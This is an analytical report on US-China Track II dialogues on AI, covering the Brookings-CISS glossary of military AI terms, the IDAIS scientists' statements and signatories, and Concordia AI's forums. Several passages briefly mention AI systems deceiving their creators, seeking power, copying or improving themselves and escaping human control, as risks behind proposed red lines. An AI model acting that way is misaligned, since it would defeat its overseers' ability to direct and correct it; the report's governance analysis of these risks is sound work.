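| Basic approach | Defines a single category | Divides the weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" |
| Main test | The weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator | An unacceptable weapon is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways humans cannot predict |
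| If a human can intervene | The weapon can still count as autonomous | The weapon is not in the unacceptable category |
| Policy attached | None in the definition | Ban unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones |

The Chinese glossary lists the five features of an unacceptable weapon under "weapons system" and states the policy under "autonomous weapons", so a reader has to combine the two entries.

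A drone that chooses and attacks targets by itself, but that an operator can call back, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Under the Chinese working paper, it would not be classed as unacceptable, because a human can stop it. If both governments promised to ban "autonomous weapons" and each followed its own text, only the United States would be giving up this drone.

A second drone, which nobody can call back but which doesn't learn, seems to fit neither category in the Chinese scheme. An unacceptable weapon apparently needs all five features, and this drone lacks the last. An acceptable weapon must allow human intervention at any time, which this drone doesn't. A vaguely worded shared definition might have hidden this gap, but the parallel entries at least let negotiators see it.

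Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that discussing definitions gave the two sides something to work on when broader talks became difficult. The aim was to find out where the definitions differed and why. The teams share only a list of terms, although Forrest called the result a "common glossary" and China Daily described it as a shared glossary that provides a common framework. Even matching entries commit neither government to anything.

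The later entries deal more with AI risks and less with weapons. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the teams proposed 20 risk terms at the twelfth round, and each side then defined nine. Brookings added its nine in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Fewer official definitions exist for these terms, so the American experts had to improvise. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a country's population, or immediately make half its infrastructure or habitable environment unusable. They cite a book on American defence planning in the 1960s for these thresholds.

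The American glossary cites no source for "loss of control." The experts use the term for situations in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives people, improves itself or copies itself. The term came up again in the next two rounds, so one exchange of definitions evidently did not settle its meaning.

### The claimed results and the 2024 nuclear statement

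By the spring of 2024, Brookings was claiming agreement on three principles. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. These weapons should have appropriate human oversight or control. Humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Fu mentions a further aim of the project, a ban on using AI weapons against civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams.

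The Chinese and American teams can both sincerely support human control and still disagree about what counts as human control in a particular case. The Chinese glossary notes that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term and interprets it to mean that a person confirms critical steps, such as verifying a target and launching a strike. The American entry, taken from a 2015 think-tank paper, requires operators to make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and be properly trained on a tested weapon. An operator who approves every strike without understanding the target might satisfy the Chinese entry but not the American one. The reverse might be true of a well-informed commander who launches a weapon that then picks its own targets.

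The nuclear principle is more precise, and Biden and Xi endorsed it at their meeting in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. Two months later, Kahl told the webinar that the dialogue's participants had agreed on the same point and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. He implied a connection but did not say that the dialogue had caused the presidents' statement.

Forrest went further and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is unlikely, because Brookings had reported the teams' agreement on nuclear decisions several months before the glossary came out, and neither glossary has an entry on the subject. The progress more likely came from the discussions themselves.

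The timing is consistent with the dialogue having had some influence, since the teams announced the principle before the presidents did. Both teams had connections to their governments, Kahl through his recent Pentagon post and CISS through the foreign ministry. But ideas could also have passed from the governments to the teams. Kahl would have known what the Biden administration could accept, and the Chinese team would have had a fair idea of Beijing's position. The experts may simply have agreed on something that officials on both sides already believed.

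Official diplomacy could also explain the Lima statement, although the one formal meeting on AI that year apparently did little to help. Hass called that meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The statement could still have come from ordinary preparations for a leaders' meeting, with or without the experts' help.

China-US Focus credited Track II channels with laying an important foundation for the official AI dialogue. In the CISS report of June 2026, Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote that Track II dialogues on AI had had "tangible policy impact", but he gave no specific example. The programme notes in CISS's own *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) include a segment on whether Track II is "merely talking".

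Influence of this kind is hard to prove, partly because the format hides it. Edelman sees governments' ability to explore ideas with "total deniability" as an advantage of Track II. An official who took an idea from the dialogue would therefore have little reason to say so, and the lack of official credit is only weak evidence against the claim. But this leaves the organisers as the main witnesses to their own success, and they have funders to satisfy. Testimony from someone who negotiated the Lima statement, or a dated briefing paper, would be much stronger evidence. Without either, it is reasonable to think that the dialogue made the principle more familiar to people close to both governments, but not that the presidents would have failed to agree without it.

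### From military AI to cyber and biological misuse

Military AI was a risky subject for a new dialogue. Guest and colleagues advise against dwelling on it, and Xiao and Zhu thought consensus might be easier to reach on the social governance of AI. Brookings and CISS chose it anyway because they feared an arms race could lead to a conflict neither country wanted. The anonymous scenarios and the work on definitions helped the two sides discuss weapons without arguing about each other's actual forces. Brookings probably could not have done this with a Chinese partner that lacked military expertise.

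The agenda has since widened. The fourteenth round covered misuse by non-state actors, and Edelman said in July 2026 that Chinese experts shared American worries about terrorists using AI to develop biological weapons. Xiao wanted the official talks to start with cyber and biological misuse. Both subjects suit a dialogue between rivals because the danger comes from third parties. Lu said at the webinar that in earlier talks on cyberspace, governments had agreed on norms of responsible behaviour but could not verify them, so they ended up accusing each other of violations. He expected AI safety to be easier because it is more technical and nobody wants to lose control of AI.

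The CISS report of June 2026 shows what the Chinese team wants to stress. Its five essays cover AI safety, wider cooperation, the two countries' routes to AGI, military AI and disinformation. They appear under their authors' own names, as do most of Brookings's publications on the dialogue, so comparing the two sides' publications shows individual participants' preferences more than any agreed position.

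The Americans ask for more detail on military matters. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl suggests that the two countries notify each other of exercises involving AI-enabled forces, compare how they test military AI, and require human approval for any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea or in the air. Sun, in the CISS report, would rather build on existing principles than rush into "substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". This difference may partly reflect what each country has published. Schneider observed that the United States had already released policies on military AI while she was waiting for comparable Chinese statements. Qi counters in the CISS report by citing China's position paper on military AI, but an exchange of testing methods would still require the PLA to reveal more than general principles.

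Their nuclear proposals differ as well. Kahl wants each side to promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems. Sun would extend the Biden-Xi principle to Britain, France and Russia, and perhaps to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Qi adds a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which matches China's long-standing policy and is not among Kahl's proposals.

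The two sides come closest on crisis communication. Kahl proposes standard procedures for cases in which an AI-enabled system does something unintended, and safeguards against faked messages between the two governments. Qi would use an emergency channel only to establish what had happened, which systems it affected and whether the problem was spreading, and would leave blame for later. Dong wants both governments to have a few hours to check a suspicious video before they respond publicly. She writes that disinformation has "barely entered the conversation" in US-China dialogues on AI. However, at least one of Schneider's scenarios was about disinformation, so the Brookings dialogue may have discussed it as a danger but not as an area for cooperation.

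The CISS report also gives far more space to economic development than the American writing does. Sun proposes cooperation on unemployment, climate forecasting, public health and technology for poorer countries, much of it through the United Nations. Brookings's spring 2024 account focuses on security, including cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes. Sun's topics would be less sensitive for both governments, but they are far from the military questions the dialogue's members were chosen to discuss.

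The sharpest difference concerns American technology restrictions. Xiao criticises export controls and investment limits in the CISS report, and she told the webinar that new sanctions made the dialogue harder. In September 2026 she asked governments to avoid imposing more sanctions just before official talks. Neither Kahl's proposals nor Brookings's spring 2024 account discusses these restrictions. Brookings can try to keep them off the programme, but CISS can still raise them in its own accounts of the dialogue because the two organisers publish separately.

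## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists and governance specialists to write a joint statement, which participants sign under their own names. The series has met five times since 2023, in or near Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Chinese institutions helped host the Beijing and Shanghai meetings but had no announced hosting role in the other three. IDAIS has changed partners every time, which allows a rough comparison of how the dialogue goes with different Chinese partners or with none. The Brookings dialogue doesn't allow this comparison because it has had the same Chinese partner for fourteen rounds.

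### The founders and the Safe AI Forum

Two of the four founders work in China. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). They convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, another Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

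The Safe AI Forum organises the series. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, helped develop the Oxford meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, hosted the new organisation legally and financially. The two separated between late 2024 and May 2025, when FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the process was complete. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the Safe AI Forum's board in a personal capacity. The forum is a US charity, according to its page *Our mission*, so American export rules apply to its work with Chinese laboratories.

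The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation, an American charity, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Both came too late to pay for the Beijing meeting, and the organisers did not say in their announcements who did. BAAI is a state-backed laboratory, not a company, so it could have paid some of the costs without contradicting the forum's statement.

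### BAAI and the Beijing meeting

BAAI was the first Chinese institution to help host an IDAIS meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024. The laboratory is state-funded and part of China's state research system. Its chairman at the time, Huang Tiejun, was also a professor at Peking University. Its founding chairman, HongJiang Zhang, had signed the IDAIS Oxford statement four months before the meeting.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), calls the Safe AI Forum the host and BAAI its partner, but does not explain how they divided the work. BAAI may have been a full co-convener with a say over every session and guest, or it may have mostly handled local arrangements. The meeting took place at a hotel, the Aman Summer Palace, so providing the venue was probably not BAAI's main contribution.

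BAAI more likely helped with permissions and contacts. The Safe AI Forum probably needed a Chinese partner unit, and BAAI was the only Chinese partner the organisers announced. BAAI was also much better placed than the forum, a small American charity, to invite senior officials and company heads. However, Yao and Zhang had their own contacts, and either could have made some of the introductions.

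The participants spent the first day on research agendas, possible regulation and the text of their statement. They recommended "red lines" that would prohibit the development of AI systems that can:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- deceive their creators
- enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks

They also proposed measures to stop developers from crossing these lines. The signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

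Three BAAI leaders signed: HongJiang Zhang, Huang and the director, Wang Zhongyuan. BAAI develops advanced models, so they were recommending limits on work that BAAI might one day want to do. Their signatures did not bind BAAI, and nobody appears to have published a plan for applying the red lines there. But the signatures show that the three were willing to associate themselves publicly with a warning about existential risk.

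### Presenting the red lines to officials and executives

On the second day, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. They presented the red lines and discussed existential risks and the need for international cooperation. According to the announcement, the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement.

That is the organisers' account, and they had good reason to emphasise a warm reception. They named Lee but no officials or ministries. Enthusiasm at a private meeting also commits an official to very little. A later regulation or speech that used the same red lines would be better evidence of influence, especially if an official linked it to the meeting.

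It is also unclear in what capacity the officials attended. The first day fits the definition of a Track II dialogue. The second may have been closer to Track 1.5, or it could have been an ordinary briefing that the officials attended as representatives of their departments. This affects how much their reaction means, because an official who attends privately can praise a proposal without implying that a ministry supports it.

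The order of events offers limited evidence about who controlled the text. According to the organisers, the scientists agreed on it before presenting it to the officials. An official who objected on the second day would therefore have been too late to change it, unless the officials had seen a draft beforehand. BAAI's leaders, however, were present while the participants were writing it.

The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 had a similar programme, with the scientists again presenting a statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives after their technical discussions. In Venice, they presented their statement to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) does not give the policymakers' nationalities. The two Tsinghua announcements about London do not mention any meeting with officials.

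Access to senior Chinese officials is therefore the clearest benefit that the organisers report from their meetings in China. Even without a Chinese host, a scientist like Yao could brief officials after returning from Venice, but a meeting in China lets officials question Bengio or Hinton themselves. It also shows them that foreign scientists support a warning that might otherwise look like one Chinese faction's opinion.

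Carnegie's study of CnAISDA argues that AI safety gained legitimacy as a possible policy priority in China when leading Chinese figures appeared at international forums and signed international statements. Its examples include the 2023 summit in Britain and a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Both came before the Beijing meeting, so they show how a dialogue might influence policy, but not that this one did.

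### The Shanghai hosts

According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum had two partners in Shanghai, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, which carries his given name. He was one of the series' founders and became one of its hosts, so it is hard to separate his institute's contribution from what he would have done anyway.

People from both institutes had already taken part in the series. Yao and He Tianxing of the Qi Zhi Institute signed the Venice statement, as did Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Similarly, HongJiang Zhang attended the Oxford meeting before BAAI hosted. The Safe AI Forum seems to find Chinese hosts among institutions whose researchers have already attended, which lets each side learn how the other works before they organise something together.

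Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not on the list of signatories, though two of his researchers are. He may have disagreed with some of the text, or thought that the head of a host institution should not sign. Because participants signed as individuals, he could stay off the list without stopping anyone else from signing. In a dialogue between two delegations, an objection from someone so senior could have delayed a joint statement.

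Changing hosts also protects the Safe AI Forum. If BAAI had refused to work on another meeting, the forum could still have gone to Shanghai, whereas Brookings would have to rebuild its dialogue if CISS withdrew. The forum would have much more trouble replacing Yao and Zhang than replacing a host. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and others, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) by IIIS, the Tsinghua computer science institute where Yao is dean. The article does not mention whether they discussed the London agenda.

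### Who signed the statements

The signatory lists are the best public evidence of who took part, but people can attend without signing, as Zhou's case shows, and others may have signed without attending. IDAIS has also since updated some of the biographical details. Its Beijing list, for example, describes Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner, although he won the prize seven months after that meeting.

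The table counts people by affiliation, not by nationality or name, so a Chinese PhD student in Zurich does not count as Chinese. The lists give no affiliation for Fu Ying, but she counts as Chinese because she was CISS's founding chair. "State bodies" means the Chinese Academy of Sciences, state-backed laboratories and government research institutes, but not universities. Anyone with posts at both a university and a company counts under the company. The Safe AI Forum organised each meeting after the Oxford one with the partner shown.

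| Meeting | Partner or co-host | All signatories | Chinese affiliations | Chinese signatories new to the series | From Chinese companies | From Chinese state bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None announced | 19 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | 24 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 31 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
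| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | At least 4 | At least 2 | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The London figures are minimums because they count only the four founders, all of whom signed, according to Tsinghua IIIS. The other totals are also slightly uncertain. The profiles on FAR.AI's website, also from IDAIS, list Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song of Berkeley as Venice signatories, but the separate Venice list omits them. The profiles also add McGurk to the Oxford and Beijing lists. Including these people would raise the Venice figures to 33 signatories, 12 of them Chinese, without changing the overall pattern.

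People with Chinese affiliations made up 54 per cent of the signatories in Beijing and 47 per cent in Shanghai, compared with 21 per cent at Oxford and 35 per cent in Venice. These totals include staff of the organisers, the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, five of whom signed in Venice. Excluding them raises the Chinese share to 59 per cent in Beijing, 54 in Shanghai, 24 at Oxford and 42 in Venice. The Beijing share is high partly because only nine foreigners besides the organisers' staff signed there, compared with 13 to 15 at each of the other meetings.

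Venice had 11 Chinese signatories, close to Beijing's 13, but fewer of them were new to the series. Nine Chinese people joined in Beijing and eight in Shanghai, compared with four in Venice. Most of the newcomers at the meetings in China did not work for the hosts. Only two of the nine in Beijing were from BAAI, and only two of the eight in Shanghai were from the host institutes.

The newcomers in Beijing included Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who specialises in governance. Both later signed in Venice and Shanghai. The newcomers in Shanghai were two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, two Fudan professors, and Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse. These additions are useful to a series that hopes to influence policy, because a group of only computer scientists might know little about how Chinese rules are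 written.

Company representatives were also more common at the meetings in China. In Beijing, the signatories included the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research, the chief executive of RealAI, and the investor Edward Tian. Only Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, represented a Chinese company in Venice. RealAI's Tian Tian returned for the Shanghai meeting, joined by a co-founder of the developer StepFun. The number of representatives from state bodies was similar at all three meetings. Meeting in China seems to have mattered more for busy executives than for researchers at state laboratories, who may travel to conferences more often as part of their work.

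Western companies were barely represented at any of the dialogues. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the first four statements. The Beijing statement had signatories from two large Chinese developers but none from a Western developer of leading AI models. A company that had built a model close to one of the red lines could have told the group how hard that line would be to test, so the shortage of Western developers probably weakened the discussion in a way that a few more academics could not have made up for.

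### Other reasons for the wider Chinese participation

Meetings with a Chinese host had wider Chinese participation, but four usable cases cannot show that the host caused it. The most obvious other explanation is the venue, since a Beijing executive can attend a local meeting for an afternoon, while a trip to Venice takes several days. Both meetings in China had Chinese hosts and none of the meetings in Europe did, so the effect of the host cannot be separated from the effect of the location. The partner-unit rule makes this overlap hard to avoid. A meeting that BAAI co-hosted in Singapore would be a better test.

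The number of signatories also rose with each of the first four statements, and the organisers had more time to meet people and build a reputation. An invitation to a first meeting is harder to accept, particularly for someone whose employer might ask why they are going. These factors probably explain some of the increase after Oxford, but not why the Venice meeting attracted fewer new Chinese participants than the Beijing one had six months earlier.

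The time of year may have slightly affected attendance. The Venice meeting was in early September, when Chinese universities were starting the autumn term. The Shanghai meeting was in late July, around the time of the World AI Conference, when many Chinese and foreign AI specialists were likely to be in the city. An organiser could have filled extra seats in Shanghai that week without much help from a host.

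The political climate also changed. The Beijing meeting took place after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold official talks on AI but before the Geneva round, so Chinese institutions had good reason to think that talking to Americans about AI risk was acceptable. By the time of the Shanghai meeting, China had also launched CnAISDA. These changes might have made more Chinese experts feel able to sign even if the organiser had been purely foreign.

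Travel controls could reduce Chinese participation abroad, but they do not easily explain the Venice figures. Reports of tighter controls on people at private AI companies date from 2025 and 2026, after the Venice meeting, though some university researchers already faced restrictions. The London meeting is a more useful case because it took place only a month before Bloomberg's report of May 2026. Yao and Zhang both attended. Fully comparing the London signatories with those in Shanghai would show whether less prominent researchers and people from companies also managed to attend.

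As founders, Yao and Zhang gave IDAIS Chinese leadership before BAAI became involved, and they probably recruited some of the Chinese participants. Tsinghua is well represented on the participant lists, with at least five people at the Shanghai meeting, including Yao and Zhang. Through these two men, the Oxford, Venice and London meetings also had a Chinese partner, and they may have had more influence over the series than any single host. What they approve, and whether they can veto a topic or a guest, is not public.

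The hosts gained few extra signatures at their own meetings. BAAI had one signatory at Oxford, three in Beijing, two in Venice and none in Shanghai. The two Shanghai hosts had four signatories between them in Venice and five at their own meeting. The hosts did not fill the room with their own staff, which a foreign organiser might worry about with a Chinese partner. The lists do not show whether a host kept anyone out. Zeng Yi, for example, signed the first three statements but not the Shanghai one, and the lists give no reason for his absence or for BAAI's.

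### Did the hosts shape the statements?

The subjects of the five statements do not follow a simple division between Chinese and Western hosts.

| Meeting | Main subject | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | International coordination | Joint action on safety research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing | Red lines | A ban on developing systems with certain dangerous abilities |
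| Venice | AI safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements between countries, proof of safety from developers, and more research on verification |
| Shanghai | Deception and loss of control | Mandatory safety evaluations, global red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Testing before release, controls on access, stronger infrastructure, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA |

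The dialogues in Venice and Shanghai built on the red lines from Beijing. According to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice signatories wanted developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. In Shanghai, the signatories added that the lines should be global and verifiable. The Beijing red lines also covered deception, more than a year before it became the main subject in Shanghai. This continuity probably owes more to the founders and returning participants than to the hosts.

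The subject of the dialogues changed most in London. The first four statements dealt mainly with AI development and its most extreme risks, while the fifth, from London, concentrated on people who might misuse AI to attack computer networks or design pathogens. Xiao Qian of CISS favoured these two subjects for official US-China talks, but the London meeting had no Chinese host. The scientists may have moved to misuse because the threat had become more urgent. They predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

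Two proposals that could be costly for Chinese companies came from meetings without a Chinese host. The Venice signatories proposed using market access as a reward or penalty, so that countries could shut out developers who failed to meet global standards. The London signatories wanted companies to delay releasing some powerful models, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Many leading Chinese developers release their models this way.

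Chinese hosts did not necessarily keep such ideas out of the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. The proposals made there could also be burdensome. A ban on systems that can improve themselves would limit any ambitious laboratory, and verifying it could require China to open its developers to outside inspection. BAAI's HongJiang Zhang and Wang Zhongyuan also signed the Venice statement, with its proposal on market access, six months after their institution hosted the Beijing meeting, so they evidently did not find the idea unacceptable, at least in a text that committed nobody.

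A host could have had more influence over what the statements leave out. The London statement and the IDAIS summaries of the other four do not mention American export controls, which Xiao raises repeatedly in the Brookings dialogue, or military use of AI, apart from concern about weapons of mass destruction. Statements from both Chinese and European meetings have these gaps, so a host's objection is not needed to explain them. Western organisers had their own reasons to avoid such subjects, and if both sides wanted to avoid one, the final text cannot show which would have insisted on leaving it out.

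Similar texts also do not prove that the hosts had no influence. BAAI might have removed a sentence from an early draft, moved a difficult session to the end of the day, or suggested a different speaker, and comparing the final statements would not reveal any of this. Earlier drafts, a list of proposed sessions, or accounts from participants who disagreed could show whether the hosts had influence, but the organisers' announcements include none of these.

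The London statement offers a rare chance to compare English and Chinese wording. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the English original and what it calls the official Chinese translation. The two texts mostly match, but their footnotes define "non-state actors" differently. The English refers to individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend and are able to misuse AI, while the Chinese refers to actors without government authorisation, whatever their motive.

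Suppose a government secretly hires a criminal group to attack a power grid. The group still seems to be a non-state actor under the English definition, because it is a criminal group outside the government, but apparently not under the Chinese definition, because a government authorised the attack. Washington and Beijing have for years accused each other of sponsoring hackers, so they could easily argue about such a case if they ever based an agreement on this statement.

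Other differences look more like slips, and a translator could have made all of them without any political purpose. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. In English, the signatories ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", and the Chinese version adds that states should make these efforts together. Where the English recommends "domestic" capacity to evaluate models, the Chinese uses *zizhu*, a word that can also suggest independence from foreign technology.

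The Safe AI Forum had no Chinese co-host in London, but this did not prevent the Chinese text from differing from the English in a few places. The English text was the original, which gives fluent English speakers an advantage during drafting, but officials in Beijing are more likely to read the Chinese one. Wherever the meeting is held, an organiser who wants both governments to work from the same proposal needs a bilingual participant to check the final translation.

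## Concordia AI as a non-state convener

Concordia AI's standing depends mainly on what its staff know and whom they can persuade to attend its events, because it belongs neither to a university, as CISS does, nor to the state research system, as BAAI does. It hosts public forums on AI safety and has run a closed workshop with foreign partners. It also reports on Chinese debates in English, often for the same people it invites.

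### The founder and the organisation

Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI governance, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025). In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Chinese AI*, he said he became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and around 2019 advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He said that after returning to Beijing, he worked with BAAI on ethical principles for AI and founded Concordia at about that time. He also wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*.

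Concordia calls itself a social enterprise, a term that describes its purpose but not its legal form. GovAI's profile of Tse uses the name "Concordia Consulting", Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* describes it as a "startup", and the host of Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduced it as an independent organisation. These descriptions could fit a company or a non-profit, and none of them includes its registration, income, funders or number of staff. Five of its people moderated panels at its forum in July 2024, so it had at least that many then.

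Tse said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia was independent, but that it also takes part in national standards committees, gives expert advice to government bodies, and helps leading AI companies write safety frameworks. When the host compared it to FAR.AI, Tse agreed that the two had similar aims but pointed to Concordia's part in national policy and standards. This work gives Concordia access to officials and a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its independence seems to mean that no ministry or university runs it, but that shows less about how freely it can criticise them.

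### From a session in Hong Kong to a forum in Shanghai

On 9 December 2023, Concordia chaired a session on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) at a conference in Hong Kong. Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised the conference, with support from several UN agencies. Concordia AI (2023) lists thirteen guests, including people from Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft Research Asia, an official from Singapore, and Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS. Tse moderated both panels.

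Michael Sellitto of Anthropic presented his company's Responsible Scaling Policy as one of several proposals, which made it less likely to draw Cai Cuihong's objection to American risk frameworks. Zhou Bowen, then at Tsinghua, wanted to govern models throughout their life cycle, and Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law proposed "consensus governance" for companies and countries. An organiser who knows both literatures can arrange such a programme fairly easily.

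The guests also discussed export controls, which the IDAIS statements don't mention. Chen and Angela Zhang of the University of Hong Kong agreed that politicians needed to move away from such competitive ideas and towards common interests. A panel doesn't have to produce an agreed text, so one speaker can raise the subject without forcing the others to take a position.

By July 2024 Concordia was hosting its own forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The table below counts the 26 outside speakers and panellists that Concordia AI (2024) names, by main affiliation. It excludes Concordia's five moderators.

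| Type of institution | Chinese | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 1 | 1 |
| Public research institutes and state-backed laboratories | 7 | 1 |
| Universities | 7 | 4 |
| Think tanks | 0 | 3 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

The forum had four themes:

- **Safety research.** Yoshua Bengio presented the interim findings of an international scientific report on AI safety. Panellists from Berkeley and three Chinese institutions agreed that existing techniques could not ensure that models were safe.
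- **Safety testing.** Researchers from CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory described their tests. Chris Meserole, who had helped start the Brookings dialogue and now ran the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wanted a shared vocabulary for terms such as "red-teaming", the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses.
- **Safety guidance.** Speakers compared policy in France, Singapore, China and the United States. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law criticised regulation based only on risk and described China's approach as based on values.
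- **International cooperation.** Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that national leaders could agree on AI safety soon. He suggested that experts first exchange good practice so that each country could improve safety in parallel.

Concordia could evidently attract senior people from state laboratories and foreign institutions. Some speakers already knew each other, since at least four of them (Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi) had signed an IDAIS statement. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had four speakers, more than any other institution, including its director, who closed the forum. A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened the forum, which probably reassured Chinese guests that the subject was acceptable.

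No Chinese company was represented, although four people from Chinese companies had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing four months earlier. Concordia works with companies, so it presumably had contacts it could have invited. Executives may have preferred a closed meeting to speaking on stage, or Concordia may have wanted a more academic programme.

The forum was public, and Concordia put recordings of the speeches online, so speakers had less freedom than in a Track II dialogue to test an idea or admit a weakness. Even so, Xue Lan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, acknowledged that the two governments might have gone into their official AI talks with different expectations, which supports Ryan Hass's account of the Geneva meeting. Both also thought unofficial expert dialogues were valuable.

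Concordia hosted another forum at the 2025 conference, which had 16 forums on AI safety and governance by Concordia's count, up from 15 the year before. Its July 2026 forum dealt with frontier models and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Topics included open-weight models and AI systems that improve themselves. Among the speakers Concordia highlighted in its *AI Safety in China* were Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Bengio, Xue and Zhou Bowen returned from the 2024 programme.

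President Xi attended the conference that year for the first time, after Premier Li Qiang attended in 2024 and 2025. Tse told Sixth Tone that he had noticed more discussion in China of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. The conference's growing political importance helps a small organisation attract guests, but may make the authorities more careful about what happens there.

All four public events took place within larger conferences that Concordia did not run. This probably spares it much of the work of obtaining conference approvals, although its accounts of the events do not describe how approval worked. It also means Concordia depends on the main organisers for a place in the programme.

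### The closed workshop in 2025

The clearest example of Concordia AI co-hosting an event was a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, held alongside the 2025 conference. The other hosts were Carnegie, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab, and two Tsinghua bodies, CISS and the Institute for AI International Governance. Concordia reported that participants came from Asia, Europe and the Americas, and from companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, and Concordia's announcement gives no names, agenda or conclusions.

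It is unlikely that any one of the six hosts controlled the guest list alone. But the workshop's subject closely matched ideas that Concordia had promoted for over a year. According to Concordia's published transcript, Tse used the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to propose international red lines, continuous testing for signs that a model was approaching them, and agreed-upon responses if it did. The workshop covered the testing and the responses. In the same month as the workshop, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a framework for managing severe AI risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception by AI systems.

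A foreign organiser who works with Concordia is therefore working with a partner that has its own policy agenda. This is unlikely to be a problem for a Western AI safety group, since many such groups already want much the same things. Concordia might be less interested in discussing jobs, surveillance or military AI, so a group that wanted to cover those topics would at least need to check.

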